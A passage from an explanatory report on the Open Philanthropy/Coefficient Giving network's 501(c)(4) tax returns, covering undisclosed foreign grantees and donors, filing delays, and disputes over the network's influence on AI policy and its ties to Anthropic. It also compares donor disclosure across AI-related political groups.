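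Two of the other grantees on the schedule, Players Philanthropy Fund and Ashgro, are fiscal sponsors, which receive and manage money for projects that have no legal entity of their own. The return lists the sponsor and briefly describes the work but does not identify the project's staff. The grant to Virtue AI, a San Francisco company, paid for prizes in a competition on the safety of language models and AI agents at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.

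## What the returns leave out and how their contents are disputed

The Action Fund's 2024 return does not name the recipients of 55% of its grant money. That share is $18.8 million for foreign recipients and $1.9 million for individuals in the United States. The IRS designed the form to omit these names, and it also keeps donors' names out of the public copies. Critics who want to trace the network's AI money have therefore relied mostly on other evidence, such as staff histories and lobbying records.

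### Names the form does not require

The public copy of Schedule B does not identify the Action Fund's contributors, so readers can only infer who finances it. The law does require private foundations, such as Good Ventures, to make their contributor lists public.

The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule F (Form 990)* (2023) tell organisations to leave the name column blank for foreign grantees, but to give the region, purpose and amount for each foreign organisation that received more than $5,000. The IRS dropped the names because of safety and security concerns when it redesigned the form for 2008. Its *Schedule F, Statement of Activities Outside the United States* (2007) explained that the agency had no authority to black out parts of Schedule F before releasing it.

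This is the largest gap for anyone studying AI grants. The IRS's European region includes the United Kingdom, so the $14.8 million the fund reported there could include money for British AI groups. Foreign grants for 2024, excluding those to individuals, total about $17.4 million. If 22% of that went to AI work, the fund's AI grants for the year would be twice the $3.8 million listed on Schedule I.

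The full filing can fill a little of the gap. Schedule F has a separate row for each foreign organisation, and a reader can search the purposes for AI. Some rows won't help, because the IRS accepts "general support" as a purpose. Schedule F may also include a few US organisations, because it covers grants that a US recipient must pass to a particular foreign organisation.

Neither schedule names individuals. The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule I (Form 990)* (2024) require only the type of assistance, the number of people and the total amount.

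### Small grants, instalments and onward spending

Schedule I leaves out any US organisation that received $5,000 or less in the year. This probably matters little for the Action Fund, because the grants on its 2024 schedule already total $94,448 more than the matching expense line. Perhaps a grantee returned money or the fund cancelled an earlier grant.

The same instructions support the view that the odd amounts for California YIMBY, Open New York and ARI come from discounting. The IRS requires organisations that use accrual accounting to report multi-year grants on Schedule I at their discounted value.

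The schedule lists only direct recipients. If ARI hires a lobbying firm or makes a grant to another group, the payment belongs on ARI's return, which doesn't have to show whose donation paid for it.

### The delay and a second fund

A grant that the Action Fund made in January 2026 may not become public until November 2027, when its 2026 return is due if it takes the usual extension. That is a year after the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Databases may not show the figures until early 2028.

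Super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, report their donors much sooner. *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) named Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, as a donor in July 2026, when the Action Fund's return for that year was still 16 months away.

From 2026, readers may also have to check a second organisation. AI Analytics' database record *Open Philanthropy Policy Fund* lists a 501(c)(4) with the tax number 39-4232601 and the same Palo Alto street address as the Action Fund. The organisation's IRS ruling dates from January 2026, and the record has no financial data. The name suggests that its founders applied before the network dropped "Open Philanthropy" in November 2025.

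The record does not show what the Policy Fund is for or whether it has made any grants, and Coefficient Giving's description of the network's structure does not mention the fund. If it makes grants, the Action Fund's return will no longer cover all of the network's 501(c)(4) spending. The Policy Fund's return for 2026 could arrive as late as November 2027.

### What other records can add

The network's grant announcements name many recipients that Schedule F does not. Open Philanthropy, for example, announced $300,000 for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, to support its Global AI Risks Initiative. The announcement does not identify the legal entity that paid. A reader could test whether it was the Action Fund by looking on Schedule F for a North American row with a similar amount and purpose in the year of the award.

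The announcements generally give a grant's subject, amount and date, and use the phrase "Open Philanthropy recommended". The entry for ARI follows that form, so only the Action Fund's return shows who paid. Open Philanthropy also listed some grants under two subjects. The $2,869,940 for its 2022 technology policy fellowship appears under both AI and biosecurity, so anyone adding up totals by subject could count it twice.

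The public record of grants is incomplete as well. Coefficient Giving may leave a grant out of it, under its privacy policy, if publication could create safety risks, for instance where a grantee works in a sensitive political environment.

Good Ventures' tax returns are a better check on who paid, because a private foundation must name its grantees, including foreign ones. Granted AI, a grants database that draws on these returns, lists $1.9 million from the foundation to Open Philanthropy in 2022. The foundation's financial year has ended in June in the past, so covering one calendar year takes two returns. If a grant is on neither return, the payer could be the Action Fund, the network's public charity or a donor-advised fund.

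Good Ventures' website is less conclusive, because a listing there does not prove that the Good Ventures foundation paid the grant. The site lists a grant to Futurewise, a housing group that also appears on the Action Fund's return. *Albert Schweitzer Foundation*, a page on the same site, describes a 2024 grant of €1,650,000, or about $1,745,172, for animal welfare work in Europe. The uneven dollar amount would at least make that grant easy to recognise on a tax return.

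These records show that the Action Fund pays out only part of the network's AI money. In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave the RAND Corporation, a large research institute, $5.5 million to study risks from advanced AI, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). That grant was larger than the highest estimate of the Action Fund's total US grants for AI that year, $4.2 million. It almost certainly came from another part of the network, because every grant of that size on the fund's 2023 schedule went to someone else. A full comparison would require adding up all the network's AI grants for the year, including those it did not announce.

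### The argument about one network

Politico made the most detailed case that Open Philanthropy had built a network of influence over AI policy. It reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy had effectively created in 2022. Open Philanthropy had also given $97 million to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and made grants to RAND and other think tanks.

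The critics in the article had two main objections. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that the focus on catastrophic risks distracted from harms AI was already causing, such as bias and misinformation. She also expected a licensing system for advanced AI to entrench leading companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The other objection came from David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics. He wanted full disclosure of who backed the fellows.

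The organisations rejected most of this. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said Open Philanthropy had no active role in choosing or placing the fellows and that many of its AI grantees did not share its concerns about catastrophe. He argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies and help smaller ones. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". RAND and CSET said that funders did not control their findings.

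The Action Fund's returns add little to that dispute. None of these organisations is on the Fund's 2024 schedule or among its identified grantees for 2023. Most of its 2022 grantees are still unidentified, so the full return for that year would be needed to check the original fellowship grant.

More recent criticism has focused on state-level lobbying. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) used public records to show that Encode AI and the Secure AI Project hired the same law firm to lobby in Nebraska within days of each other. They spent nearly $50,000 there between January and mid-March 2026. Nick Beckstead, who leads the Secure AI Project, worked at Open Philanthropy for seven years, and the project's policy director also used to work there.

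Encode AI replied that it is nonpartisan and works with both parties, and the Secure AI Project gave a similar answer. The evidence for coordination between the two groups is fairly strong, but the link to Coefficient Giving is based on past employment. The article traces Encode AI's early funding mainly to Pierre Omidyar's philanthropies, and the Secure AI Project does not disclose its donors. Neither group appears on the Action Fund's 2024 schedule or among its identified grantees for 2023.

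In September 2026, Crozier (2026) argued in the Washington Examiner article *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that Anthropic's allies were backing organisations that warn about AI. Another Examiner article, *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, criticised the Tarbell Center, which pays for journalists to cover AI. The center's director, Cillian Crosson, replied that funders have no editorial control and that fellows and their newsrooms have complete autonomy. The Tarbell Center is absent from the Action Fund's known grants for 2023 and 2024, but it could still have received a small grant in 2023, a grant since 2024, or money from another part of the network.

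The critics' claims about ARI and IFP Action have more support in the returns, which confirm that the Action Fund made a large grant to ARI and apparently supplied all of IFP Action's income in 2023. Staff have also moved between these organisations. Coefficient Giving's *Caleb Watney* records that Watney, a co-founder of the Institute for Progress, joined the network in 2026 and now oversees its work on US AI policy.

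Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* acknowledges that many of its staff work with organisations that benefit from its grants or have close personal ties to them. It describes these ties as a useful source of information that also creates conflicts to manage. The returns show who paid a grantee, but they contain no evidence about whether the funder directed the grantee's work.

Coefficient Giving also disputes the idea of a single donor. Before it changed its name from Open Philanthropy, it wrote that it was "increasingly incorrect to think about Open Philanthropy as a single unified funder", because more of its money was coming from other partners. That trend may be real, but Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* still called Good Ventures its main funder.

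*The $43 Billion Machine*, a hostile advocacy report from the Bull Moose Project, says Coefficient Giving made $135 million in political donations, all to Democrats. If that figure refers to the network's own political spending, it conflicts with the returns. The Action Fund's reported and implied political spending from 2022 to 2024 was $3.7 million, and the network's charities are not allowed to donate to campaigns. The $135 million makes more sense as Moskovitz's personal giving, which would not appear on these returns.

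### The ties to Anthropic

The network's personal links to Anthropic are well documented. Politico reported that Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in the company in 2021 and that Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants, sat on the company's board. Holden Karnofsky, a director of the Action Fund, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and once shared a home with her brother Dario. The Action Fund's return lists Karnofsky's board seat but not his marriage, because the form covers family ties among an organisation's own leaders but not their relatives' jobs elsewhere.

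Levine told Politico that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic and that it was "misguided" to suggest that money motivated the network or its grantees. Moskovitz promised that any returns from his investment "will be entirely redirected back into our philanthropic work".

He and Tuna later gave the shares away. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* report from the day of Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026, which said the couple moved their stake to a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally from selling it. Levine, now speaking for the couple, declined to name the nonprofit. Moskovitz said that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and he called on Anthropic and its rivals to slow down.

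The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* describes the recipient as Moskovitz's charity and values the stake at roughly $500 million. The shares would have been worth billions by the time of the debut. The transfer supports the couple's claim that they do not stand to gain personally, but it does not remove every interest in Anthropic's success. A higher share price would give the nonprofit more to spend, and the nonprofit may belong to the network.

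The Action Fund's 2024 return lists all of that year's contributions as publicly traded securities. Anthropic's shares did not trade publicly until November 2026, so the $79.3 million gift was not Anthropic stock. The 2025 return will show whether the Action Fund received the Anthropic stake, because the stake would be about twelve times the fund's total assets at the end of 2024 and the form has a separate category for shares in private companies.

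ARI's president, Brad Carson, also co-founded Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that campaigns for AI safeguards and has received large donations from Anthropic. Public First Action does not appear on the Action Fund's 2024 schedule, and the returns provide no evidence that the fund has ever paid it.

### How other AI political groups disclose their money

Public First Action's own funding is hard to trace. In April 2026, *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, criticised the group for demanding openness from AI companies while hiding most of its donors. The article noted that the group had passed at least $5.5 million to super PACs. Anthropic had barred the use of its $20 million gift in federal elections, so unnamed donors must have supplied the $5.5 million.

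The amounts have grown since then. At the end of June 2026, Axios reported that Public First Action said it had raised $80 million (*AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*). Anthropic had given $20 million by then. Earle (2026), in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, reported a second $20 million from Anthropic in late July.

Transformer contrasted the group with its main opponent, Leading the Future, a super PAC that discloses all its donors, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. But Leading the Future also funds Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) that probably has other, undisclosed donors.

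| Group | Type | What the public can learn about donors | What the public can learn about payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action Fund | 501(c)(4) | No names on its return | US grantees, about eleven months after the year ends |
| Public First Action | 501(c)(4) | Anthropic; most others are anonymous | Transfers to super PACs, in those committees' filings |
| Leading the Future | Super PAC | All names | Election spending, during the campaign |
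| Build American AI | 501(c)(4) | Leading the Future; others are anonymous | US grantees, on its yearly return |

Nathan Leamer of Build American AI has accused Transformer of bias because its funders include Open Philanthropy and the Tarbell Center. Transformer printed the accusation in *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* and linked to a full list of its donors. It has also criticized Public First Action, which a publication that simply promoted AI safety groups would probably not do.

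In *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), the Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for stricter election finance rules, counted more than $180 million from AI companies and their leaders to super PACs and "dark money" groups ahead of the 2026 midterms. It defines dark money groups as those that spend on elections without disclosing where the money came from. The Action Fund's political spending in 2024 fits that description, although it was only $1.2 million and the return does not connect it with AI.

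The centre wants stronger disclosure rules for election money. If such rules covered only election spending, they would not apply to most of the Action Fund's work, including its grants for research and lobbying, and would not require it to name its foreign grantees.
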